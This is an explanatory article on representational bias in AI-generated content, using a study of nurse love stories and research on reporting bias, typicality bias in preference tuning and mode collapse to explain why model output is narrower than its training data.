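# Representational bias in AI-generated content: when typical output fails the person using it

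## What does it mean for generated content to be typical and still fail the person using it?

Representational bias in AI-generated content is a systematic skew in who appears in the output of generative models and how they are portrayed. Generative models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from a very large body of existing text or images and produce new material that fits those patterns. This is most of what makes their output useful, but it also means they tend to omit or oversimplify people whom the existing material rarely mentions, or mentions only in connection with one topic, even when every sentence is fluent and unobjectionable.

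A male nurse who has a husband asks a chatbot for a short love story about a nurse. The chatbot writes about Sarah, a nurse who falls in love with a man named Marcus. Plenty of nurses are women with husbands, so the story is realistic, and it does what he asked. But it doesn't reflect his own life, and if he asks again, he will probably get another story about a woman who falls in love with a man.

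Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, tested almost exactly this request. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from late 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, wrote 201 brief, realistic love stories centred on a nurse. Three other language models judged each story, and Rios-Sialer averaged their verdicts into scores between 0 and 1. "The nurse is a man" scored 0.017 and "the nurse is a woman" scored 0.726. A different-sex couple scored 0.990 and a same-sex couple scored 0.000. The two gender scores add up to less than 1 because the judges had to answer "no" whenever the text left the nurse's gender unclear. They disagreed about what counts as clear, so one found a female nurse in 60% of the stories and another in 86%, but none found a male nurse in more than 2%.

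### How a model arrives at Sarah

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the story ends. The probability of a whole story is therefore a product:

P(story | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

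Suppose that early in a story about a nurse, "her" has a probability of 0.95 and "his" 0.05. About one run in twenty will then use "his", and the rest of that story will follow from the nurse being male. A setting called temperature (T) changes the odds before the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while 0.5 lowers the chance of "his" from one in twenty to about one in 360. Rios-Sialer used a temperature of 1, so the near-absence of men in the Haiku stories was already present in the model's probabilities.

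Training gives a language model probabilities for a range of outputs, and a model that samples faithfully from them will still produce less common cases, though at lower rates. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) is therefore a little too strong in describing language models as trained to produce the statistically most likely output, which would mean that users mostly see the majority case.

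Those probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. This pulls the model towards the training distribution, the relative frequency of different texts in its training data. In post-training, developers tune the model further on instructions with good answers, human ratings and other rewards, which shifts the probabilities towards approved output. A chatbot's typical nurse story therefore reflects both what people wrote and what developers and raters rewarded. Either stage can contribute to mode collapse, in which output concentrates on the most probable options.

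### Typical of what?

People who argue about bias in generated text are often comparing the output with different things. Some compare it with the training text, asking whether male nurses appear about as often in the output as in that text. Developers seldom publish their training data, so hardly anyone outside these companies can check, and researchers use substitutes such as collections of novels or television scripts.

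Others mean a reference population, the real group of people to compare the generated ones with. Women make up around 87% of registered nurses in the United States, according to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, which draws on a 2025 labour survey. That leaves about 13% who are men, but men make up only a little over 2% of Haiku's nurses, even when every ambiguous story is excluded.

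The real share of same-sex couples is much less certain. Rios-Sialer puts it at no more than about 16%, a deliberately high upper limit based on the highest published rates of gay, lesbian and bisexual nurses, which come from a self-selected sample. No federal survey of US nurses records sexual orientation, and identifying as gay or bisexual is not the same as having a partner of the same sex. A share of zero is very probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

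The person who asked for a story is reading just one, and population shares are little help in judging whether it suits him.

A model can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Suppose men are 5% of the nurses in the training text and 13% of the nurses in hospitals. A model that writes male nurses 5% of the time matches its training text but misrepresents the profession. Retuning it to 13% would make it match the profession but not the text. Neither version helps the man in the example much, because most of his attempts will still produce a woman, and the few male nurses he gets may well have wives. A model that never writes a male nurse matches neither the text nor the population, yet it can give a married woman on a cardiac ward what she wanted every time.

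The gap between text and reality in that example is common. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) calls it reporting bias, meaning that how often people write about a kind of situation may not match how often it happens.

Users are also unlikely to notice a skew relative to the training text or the population, because it shows up only across many outputs and a user normally sees one. In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) collected 198 love stories from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing in spring 2023, using a prompt that left the couple's gender open. One was clearly about a queer couple. If 198 different people had each requested one of these stories, 197 of them would have had no reason to suspect a skew.

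Whether Sarah's story fails the nurse depends on what he wanted it for. It would work as a reading exercise for a class, but not as something to read aloud at his anniversary. Gillespie considers the objection that a user could simply ask for two men, and grants that the tools he tested wrote about two men whenever he requested it. But he replies that users tend to stay with defaults, and that visibility also matters for readers who would never think to ask. This is a good argument on behalf of the public, but it applies less to the nurse, whose problem one extra line in the prompt would largely have solved. He would still have to write a line that a woman with a husband doesn't need.

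### Nothing to fact-check

Hallucination, the better-known failing of language models, occurs when a model generates false information as though it were true, such as a court case that never took place. A reader can catch it by checking a single output against the facts. That check would find nothing wrong with Sarah's story, because it is fiction and nurses like her exist. Rios-Sialer observes that formal treatments of hallucination often come down to a yes-or-no test of whether an output is valid, and such a test cannot detect a skew across outputs, even when two hundred valid stories together give a badly wrong picture of who nurses are.

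The two failings can overlap. If the man had mentioned his husband and the model had then given him a wife, the output would have been false about him and would also have followed the model's default. People may also mistake an atypical output for a false one. Gillespie wonders whether the one user who received the love story about two men would have dismissed it as a hallucination, although the prompt didn't ask for a man and a woman.

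### What kind of harm this is

If the story contains no error, a complaint against it needs another basis, and researchers usually describe the problem as harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits Barocas and colleagues (2017) with the standard distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives people of opportunities or resources, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm occurs when the way a system portrays a social group affects what people believe and feel about the group, and through that its standing in society. A model that marked men down when sorting applications for nursing posts would cause allocational harm. The love story doesn't deprive anyone of opportunities or resources, so any harm it does is representational.

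Chien and Danks distinguish representational harm from material harm with the example of a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the money but may now think worse of themselves. Chien and Danks reviewed the definitions in use and argue that most exclude this kind of harm, because nearly all rely on observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They argue that behaviour is evidence of the harm, not the harm itself. Counting stereotyped sentences does not show whether anyone came to believe them, since people bring their own experience and judgement to what they read. Unflattering associations are also not always wrong. A model that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy accurately, and deleting the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers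 need.

Chien and Danks therefore widen the definition of representational harm to include changes in how a person thinks and feels about a group, including their own, if they may in turn injure someone. Their examples include a narrowing of the options a person considers, and they mention male nurses, who face questions about their competence and masculinity. On this account, the twentieth Sarah could harm the man in the example even if nobody ever treats him differently.

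Chien and Danks somewhat overstate how behaviourist the older definitions are, since the 2023 one already includes beliefs and attitudes. Their main addition is how readers see themselves and what is open to them. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) treats something similar as a separate category, "aspirational harms", which affect how people form their aspirations. Under the wider definition, the harm can no longer be identified from the text alone, because the same story may discourage one nurse and have no effect on another. Chien and Danks accept that tracing an effect to particular conversations might take years or even decades of follow-up.

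*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosophy of language to distinguish what a system does with words from the resulting effect in the world, and uses "harm" only for the effect. By that standard, the Haiku scores describe the system's behaviour but do not yet measure harm.

### "Nurse" and "male nurse"

The form of the failure depends on whether the prompt names a group. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Laissez-Faire Harms* that research on bias had mostly used prompts that state an identity, such as "The Black woman works as a …", but people can encounter bias in everyday use without mentioning identity. When a prompt names a group, the main risk is a stereotype, where the model gives someone a trait or role because of their group. When it names none, the model has to supply an identity itself,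 and it tends to choose the one usually treated as the norm.

The term comes from linguistics. English, for example, marks the plural with an -s and leaves the singular bare. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) trace how scholars extended the idea from grammar to social categories, noting that American texts often label people who are not white by race and usually leave white people unlabelled. Similarly, people say "gay wedding" but rarely "straight wedding", and "female politician" but just "politician" for a man, which leaves the group treated as normal without a label.

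Cheng and colleagues treat men as the unmarked gender, which is reasonable for English text in general. Among nurses, though, women are the unmarked gender and men get the label, as in "male nurse." The default therefore depends on the word and its setting as well as on which group holds more power overall.

Rios-Sialer tested the effect of a marker by starting the model's story with "At the altar, the nurse and". Adding "her partner" raised the score for a female nurse only from 0.917 to 0.992. Adding "his partner" raised the male score from 0.023 to 0.867, as it should, but it also raised the score for a same-sex couple from 0.033 to 0.199, although the added words didn't give the partner's sex. The word "partner" alone cannot explain this increase, since the same-sex score was 0.007 after "her partner". In a few of the "his partner" stories, the man at the altar was not the nurse, and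 the model added a separate female nurse.

Our nurse gets Sarah when he leaves his identity out of the request. If he supplies the marker himself and asks for a gay man, he may meet the other form of the failure and get a story about the difficulties of being gay, when all he wanted was a love story about a nurse. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 model play a person whom a friend asks about holiday plans. When the model played a "cis man", meaning a man who is not transgender, its answer was about ageing parents and a smaller gathering at their place. When it played a gay man, its answer was about relatives who don't understand, and an aunt who had asked at Christmas dinner whether the boyfriend was "just a friend". Ghosal and colleagues find neither answer objectionable on its own, and they accept that some groups do meet certain kinds of trouble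 more often. They object to the same theme recurring in reply to a neutral question.

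## Would a model that copied its training data perfectly serve every user?

A model that reproduced its training distribution exactly would still fail many people, even though every kind of person would appear in its output as often as in the text it learned from. Chatbots don't work this way, partly because post-training shifts the probabilities, but many complaints about bias amount to a wish that models would stick to the data. Some of the failures would come from flaws in the data, and others would remain even if the data represented the population perfectly.

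### Who gets written about

Rettberg and Wigers (2025) point out in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* that a language model is a model of text, not of the world. In their example, the English Wikipedia has more articles about men than men's careers and leadership roles would predict. Its profiles of men also focus more on work, while those of women focus more on family. A model that copied Wikipedia exactly would reproduce both patterns.

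Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could measure the gap directly because they studied OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training text. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Words for women outnumbered words for men in only 28 occupations, most strongly for "homemaker". Overall, women's share of the gendered words was lower than their share of the actual US jobs. The method is crude, since the "he" in a sentence about a nurse may be the patient, but such errors are unlikely to explain the results for the other 192 occupations. Without post-training, OLMo's output stayed close to the proportions in the text but leaned slightly further towards men.

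The skew can also run the other way. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, and found that even before post-training it portrayed workers as women more often than US labour statistics would suggest, for nearly all of 84 occupations. Neither model matched the workforce, but the two studies used different prompts. Thaler and colleagues had their model continue sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …", while Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write a worker's life story, so the reversal may come from the prompts as much as from the data.

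A skew in who appears can also affect subjects unrelated to gender. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, collected about 300 Google images for each of 40,000 English words. The more abstract the word, the more likely its images were to contain people. Because online images of people show more men than women, abstract ideas become associated with men through sampling alone.

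### What people leave out

Even a perfectly balanced set of writers would leave a distorted record, because people don't write down what everyone already knows. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), the main early work on this reporting bias, compares mentions of ordinary events using Google's counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes came up in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

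Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be as informative as the situation needs and no more, so people don't usually mention "the man with two legs". The second is that people write about what interests them, whether or not it is common. The distortion affects human learners too. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals matched the incomplete colour information in what sighted people say.

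It is less clear how far this applies to descriptions of people. People say "blue banana" but rarely "yellow banana", and *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) tested whether they mention gender in the same way when describing workers. On the discussion site Reddit, the study found 24,441 nurses labelled as male and 11,889 labelled as female, although most nurses are women. On Wikipedia, the female label was more common. Across all 37 occupations studied, the frequency of gender labels was only weakly related to how far one gender dominated the job (a correlation of 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia, where 0 means no relationship). On Reddit, both male and female labels became more frequent as women's share of the job rose, and Ju and colleagues conclude that writers treat women's jobs as more gendered in general.

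That result counts against a simple version of reporting bias, but perhaps less strongly than it seems. An occupation dominated by one gender has few members of the other, so writers could label every one of them and barely change the total. Women are 3.5% of US carpenters but 41% of the carpenters whose gender Reddit users labelled. Users seem to mention a carpenter's gender more often when it is unusual, much as people would mention the color of a blue banana.

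The labelled cases are also often about gender itself. Ju and colleagues read 20 Reddit comments that mentioned a male nurse and 20 that mentioned a male carpenter. About 60% of the nurse comments were about gender in the job, against 30% of the carpenter comments. The samples are tiny, but a model that copied such text would tend to treat a male nurse as a subject for discussion.

More data will not necessarily fix this. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of billions described where things were in relation to each other, because people write "a cat and a dog" without adding which is on the left. Larger datasets, larger models and captions from other languages did not give the image models they tested this spatial skill, but asking annotators for the information helped. However, Liu, Eisenschlos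 and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that very large language models could overcome some reporting bias about the typical colours of objects. Kamath and colleagues set colour aside as an easier case because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same black, so a model can recombine what it has seen. Nobody has shown whether descriptions of people are more like spatial relations or colours. A model that does overcome reporting bias is no longer copying the frequencies in its training text.

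### Four users in five

Suppose 80% of users come from one group and 20% from another, and the training text has exactly the same split. Everyone sends the same unspecified prompt, one that leaves the character's identity open, and would like a character from their own group. Real users are less uniform than that, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

If the model samples in proportion to its training data, a majority user sees a character of their own group 80% of the time and a minority user 20% of the time. The average chance of a match across all users is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the model always writes a majority character, the average rises to 0.80 and the minority user's chance falls to zero.

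| What the model writes | Match for a majority user | Match for a minority user | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups in proportion | 80% | 20% | 0.68 |
| Always the majority | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Each group half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

More generally, if a share q of the output shows majority characters, then

average match = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Each percentage point that moves from the minority to the majority adds 0.6 points to the average, up to q = 1. A system that developers judge on average fit therefore scores best by dropping the minority altogether. With a majority share of p, the gain per point is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is more than half, so even a group that makes up 49% of users would be dropped. The only policy in the table that treats both kinds of user alike has the lowest average.

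Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that then occurs, so it does not reward leaving out the minority. Scoring whole outputs by how many people they suit does create that incentive, and human ratings in post-training can work this way.

A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would still serve some people badly, especially those who differ from the majority in several ways. If two independent characteristics each split 80/20, the output would fully match a user in the majority on both 64% of the time, compared with 4% for a user in the minority on both.

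### The most common trait in a group

Naming the group in the prompt does not solve the problem, because the same arithmetic applies within the group. If 60% of a group share some trait, a model that always includes it is wrong about the other 40%. If a description combines five such traits and they are independent, it fully fits only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the group. Real traits tend to occur together, so the true figure would usually be higher, but a description of the typical member can still fit very few people in the group.

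A model may not even find a group's common traits. Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, naming only the nationality. The Norwegian stories had mountains and fjords, and often a girl from a small village who wanders into the forest and meets spirits. They argue that this is Norway as outsiders see it. A model that learned mostly from American text would connect fjords with cruises and the film *Frozen*, whereas one that learned from a local newspaper would connect them with ferries, bridges and factories. Rettberg and Wigers could not inspect OpenAI's training data, so this explanation is an inference from the stories. It fits what Gordon and Van Durme say about interest, because a trait can come to represent a group by setting it apart, even if it plays little part in most members' lives. An accountant in Oslo who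 asks for a Norwegian story may therefore get one that looks nothing like her daily life.

### In defence of a likely guess

There is a reasonable case for defaulting to the most likely output. A story about a nurse has to include some nurse, and if the model knows nothing about the person asking, a woman is the most likely fit. Any other rule would disappoint more people. Some of the associations are also accurate. Thaler and colleagues found that although women were underrepresented in their training text, it still reflected a real division of labour, with women more prominent in care work and men in construction. Gordon and Van Durme, who documented the distortion, also accept that how often something appears in text is sometimes more useful than how often it occurs in reality. For example, given that John is a person, it is more useful to infer that he has a job than that he has skin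 cells, although only the second is certain.

This argument works for a single guess, but it doesn't support copying the data. Someone who wants the best guess about a stranger should choose a model that always writes the majority, which scores 0.80, over one that reproduces the proportions in its data, which scores 0.68. Proportional output is better suited to tasks such as inventing 200 nurses for a training course, where the whole set should resemble the profession. The user still has to decide which real group the set should match. Gadhia and colleagues treat labour statistics as a reference point, not a target.

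The defence also applies only where the task forces a guess, and many tasks don't. Relationship advice can use "your partner", and a letter template can leave a gap for the name. Even a story can often avoid specifying gender. When Gadhia and colleagues told OLMo 3 the gender of the person it was to write about, 15.9% of the narratives were still in the first person without a gendered pronoun. Gender is harder to leave open in a picture of a nurse's face. A chatbot can also ask the user, although a question before every short story would soon become tiresome.

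When a model has to guess, its average accuracy doesn't show which users get the wrong guesses. Suppose 80 majority users and 20 minority users each request one story. The proportional model produces 32 mismatches on average, 16 in each group, so a minority user is four times as likely to get one. The model that always writes the majority version produces only 20 mismatches, but all of them go to minority users. Someone could still prefer that model when a mismatch does little harm, as with a throwaway story, but its higher average accuracy is not enough to justify the choice.

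Repetition weakens the defence further. If it rains one day in five, a forecaster who predicts dry weather every day is wrong 20% of the time, but those errors affect everyone in town. A model that always assumes the user belongs to an 80% majority is wrong equally often, and its errors always affect the same 20% of users. Proportional sampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Over ten requests, a minority user has about an 11% chance of never seeing a character from their own group, compared with about one in ten million for a majority user.

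## Why is output often narrower than the data the model learned from?

Chatbot output is often more one-sided than it would be if models sampled in proportion to their training data. For example, male nurses were much rarer in the Haiku stories than they are in US hospitals. The training text may explain part of that gap. Post-training can widen it by making answers that were already likely even more likely. One proposed reason is that the people who rate a model's answers prefer familiar ones.

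### A preference for the familiar

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. This fits older findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

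Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer as

reward = true quality + α · log π_ref(answer)

where π_ref(answer) is the probability of the answer before this stage of training, a rough measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out below.) Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn rewards into choices between two answers, an α of 1 would mean that raters choose an answer twice as probable as an equally good rival two times out of three.

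Tuning on reward alone would let the chatbot drift into odd text that happens to score well, so the usual objective also penalizes distance from the earlier model. Developers look for the tuned model π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the price of each unit of distance. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That requires reward − β · log(π/π_ref) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

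π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last step is to put in the reward from above. Its typicality term becomes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β, so

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer)^γ · exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely outputs even more likely relative to unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature T has much the same effect, with 1/T as the power. But tuning changes the model's own probabilities, so sampling at a temperature of 1 no longer gives the original odds.

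Suppose two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%. If α equals β, then γ = 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. At γ = 5 the split is 88/12, and as γ grows further the more likely answer's probability approaches 100%. A real difference in quality can offset this shift. The less likely answer would keep its 40% if raters thought it better by about 0.41α, whatever the value of β.

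Squaring the 87/13 split among US nurses gives 2.2% men, almost exactly the share in the Haiku stories. But the share of men among the nurses in Anthropic's training text may be well below 13%, and many combinations of starting share and γ give 2%, so the match isn't evidence that γ was 2 for Haiku.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more probable under a base model (a model before any post-training) tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model.

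This is good evidence that α is above zero, but weaker evidence of the size of γ. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer and better organized one may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate would include a preference for it as bias. The test also used the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula would not show how much any particular chatbot has narrowed.

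Reward models can also favour one answer over another when people rate them about equally. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely among answers that people rated about equally good. A chatbot tuned on such scores may come to favour one story over another that readers consider just as good.

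### A group is more than one answer

The 60/40 calculation treats each group as a single outcome. Stories about women and stories about men each come in many versions, though, and sharpening acts on whole texts. If all the stories are equally good and γ = 2, a group's share after tuning is proportional to

(its original share)² × (the chance that two texts drawn from that group are identical)

A group whose stories are all alike therefore gains, and a group with varied stories loses. Here are three ways to divide up the same 60/40 starting point:

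| Stories before tuning | Majority share after tuning | Minority share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One majority story, one minority story | 69% | 31% |
| Three equally likely majority stories, one minority story | 43% | 57% |
| One majority story, four equally likely minority stories | 90% | 10% |

In the middle row, the minority overtakes the majority because its one stock story had a probability of 40%, while no single majority story had more than 20%. Someone who counted characters would see better representation, but every minority character would have the same plot. The formula therefore predicts how varied the stories will be better than it predicts how many will be about men. After tuning, a group that the training text always portrays in the same way could appear more often without being any less stereotyped.

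### Told to answer 70/30

A chatbot can also fail to vary its answers when the prompt states how often each should appear. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B instead. When they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

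Describing the distribution was easy here because the prompt included the numbers. But Jang and colleagues found a similar difference when GPT-4o had to estimate the public's answers to 100 questions from US opinion surveys. They measured the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the differences in each option's share, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4o's direct estimates were 0.22 from the real survey results on average. When it answered as 100 imaginary respondents, one at a time, the pooled answers were 0.46 away. In a repeat test, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. A model may therefore estimate the share of nurses who are men fairly well and still hardly ever write about a male nurse. This is also why some researchers ask for a distribution as a remedy.

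GPT-4o was no better at choosing at random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. Raising the temperature could not fix this. For some of the target distributions, the model favoured its top answer over the runner-up by more than a million to one. Reaching a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

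To see where in training the problem arises, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage. They gave it five target distributions, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers.

| OLMo-2 after | What the stage adds | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitation of example answers to instructions | 0.321 |
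| Direct preference optimization | Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that software can check | 0.442 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would score 0.54 on these five targets, so OLMo-2 ends up most of the way to complete collapse. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, scores exactly 0.54 after instruction tuning. More training does not always narrow output. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens of mostly code, without instruction tuning, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203.

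These figures only partly fit Zhang and colleagues' account, in which typicality bias enters through human preferences. OLMo-2 moved 0.085 further from its targets during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and preference training added a similar 0.090. Mistral-7B is a clearer example, because its average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 even though its developers describe supervised fine-tuning with no reinforcement learning from human ratings. Training on single good answers may be enough to teach a model to give one good answer, which is what most users want for factual questions such as the capital of Norway.

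Base models are not reliable either. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen each missed both uneven five-way targets by more than 0.2. Tuning helped once, on a 70/30 target, where the tuned Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 and its base model missed by 0.15. But on a fair coin, tuning increased Llama's error from 0.05 to 0.41, so the good result doesn't look like a general ability to sample.

### Too narrow or too varied

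Some models err in the opposite direction. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model's variety with that of a chosen target, such as the answers real people gave to a survey. They start from the collision probability C, the chance that two independent draws give the same result. For a target split 80/20,

C(target) = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

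which is the same sum as the average match under proportional output in the four-users-in-five example. The collision ratio is then

R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio of 1 means that the model's output is as repetitive as the target. A model that always writes the majority has a C of 1 and an R of about 1.47, so it is too narrow. A model that splits its output evenly has a C of 0.5 and an R of about 0.74, so it is too varied. The ratio does not measure which group appears more often, so a model that wrote the 20% minority 80% of the time would also score 1.

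Skobelev and colleagues break the expected ratio into parts to show why it can fall on either side of 1:

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(target)

Variance is how much a model's probabilities would differ if developers trained it again on fresh samples of the same data. Squared bias measures the error that remains after averaging over those runs. Neither can be negative, so they can only increase repetition. Alignment is positive when the average error adds probability to options that were already common, and negative when it takes probability away from them.

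If the target is 80/20 and the average model is at 90/10, the errors are +0.1 and −0.1. Squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and alignment is 2 × (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.12. Ignoring variance, R is 1 + (0.02 + 0.12)/0.68, or about 1.21. If the average model is at 70/30 instead, alignment is −0.12, which is larger in magnitude than the squared bias, so R falls to about 0.85. An imperfect model may therefore produce too many minority characters.

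The same paper limits how large the mismatch in variety can be:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model)

The left side is the absolute difference between the two collision probabilities. The KL divergence on the right is the average of log(target probability/model probability) over results drawn from the target. It is large when the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. The proof treats a collision as an event involving a pair of draws, so the difference cannot exceed the distance between the distributions of such pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half their KL divergence. Two independent draws have twice the KL divergence of one, so the bound becomes the square root of the KL divergence for a single draw. For an 80/20 target and a 90/10 model, the difference is 0.14 and the bound is 0.21.

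KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In KL(target‖model), a model that never writes the 20% minority has an infinite divergence, so the limit guarantees the right variety only for models that give every group some probability. The penalty in preference tuning reverses the order to KL(tuned‖earlier), and dropping the same minority then adds a penalty of only β log(1/0.8), or about 0.22β. Even a slightly higher reward for the remaining outputs can outweigh that penalty.

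Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make output narrower. Early in training on the US General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22, leaving it with less than half of its original variety.

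Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of programs written by models and by people. Before further fine-tuning, the ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Qwen3.5-4B, which was too narrow on the surveys, was too varied on these programming tasks. Further fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below, so a lack of variety is evidently not a fixed property of language models.

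None of this refutes typicality bias. The fine-tuning worked because the examples came from the population the model had to imitate, and the bound applies to a model that is getting closer to that population. Preference tuning instead moves a model toward whatever raters reward, and Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that its narrowing effects persist however much preference data developers collect. Developers also have no survey of nurse love stories to train on, so they would first have to decide what the right mix is.

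### Time is a river

The best-known evidence that chatbots repeat themselves and each other comes from Jiang and colleagues. They had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests, of the kind people send to chatbots, 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the paper's opening example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers formed two clusters when plotted, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

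Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what this evidence proves. They had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, so one image dominated and the rest were rare, with no real second cluster. Time was also a convenient choice of subject, because it produced some of the least varied metaphors of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

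Their more serious objection is that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues compared such answers with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 makes 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggests.

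Part of the disagreement is about wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as finding "just two primary clusters" and calling for solutions in training. In a milder version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot, caution that the unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and treat training as one part of the solution.

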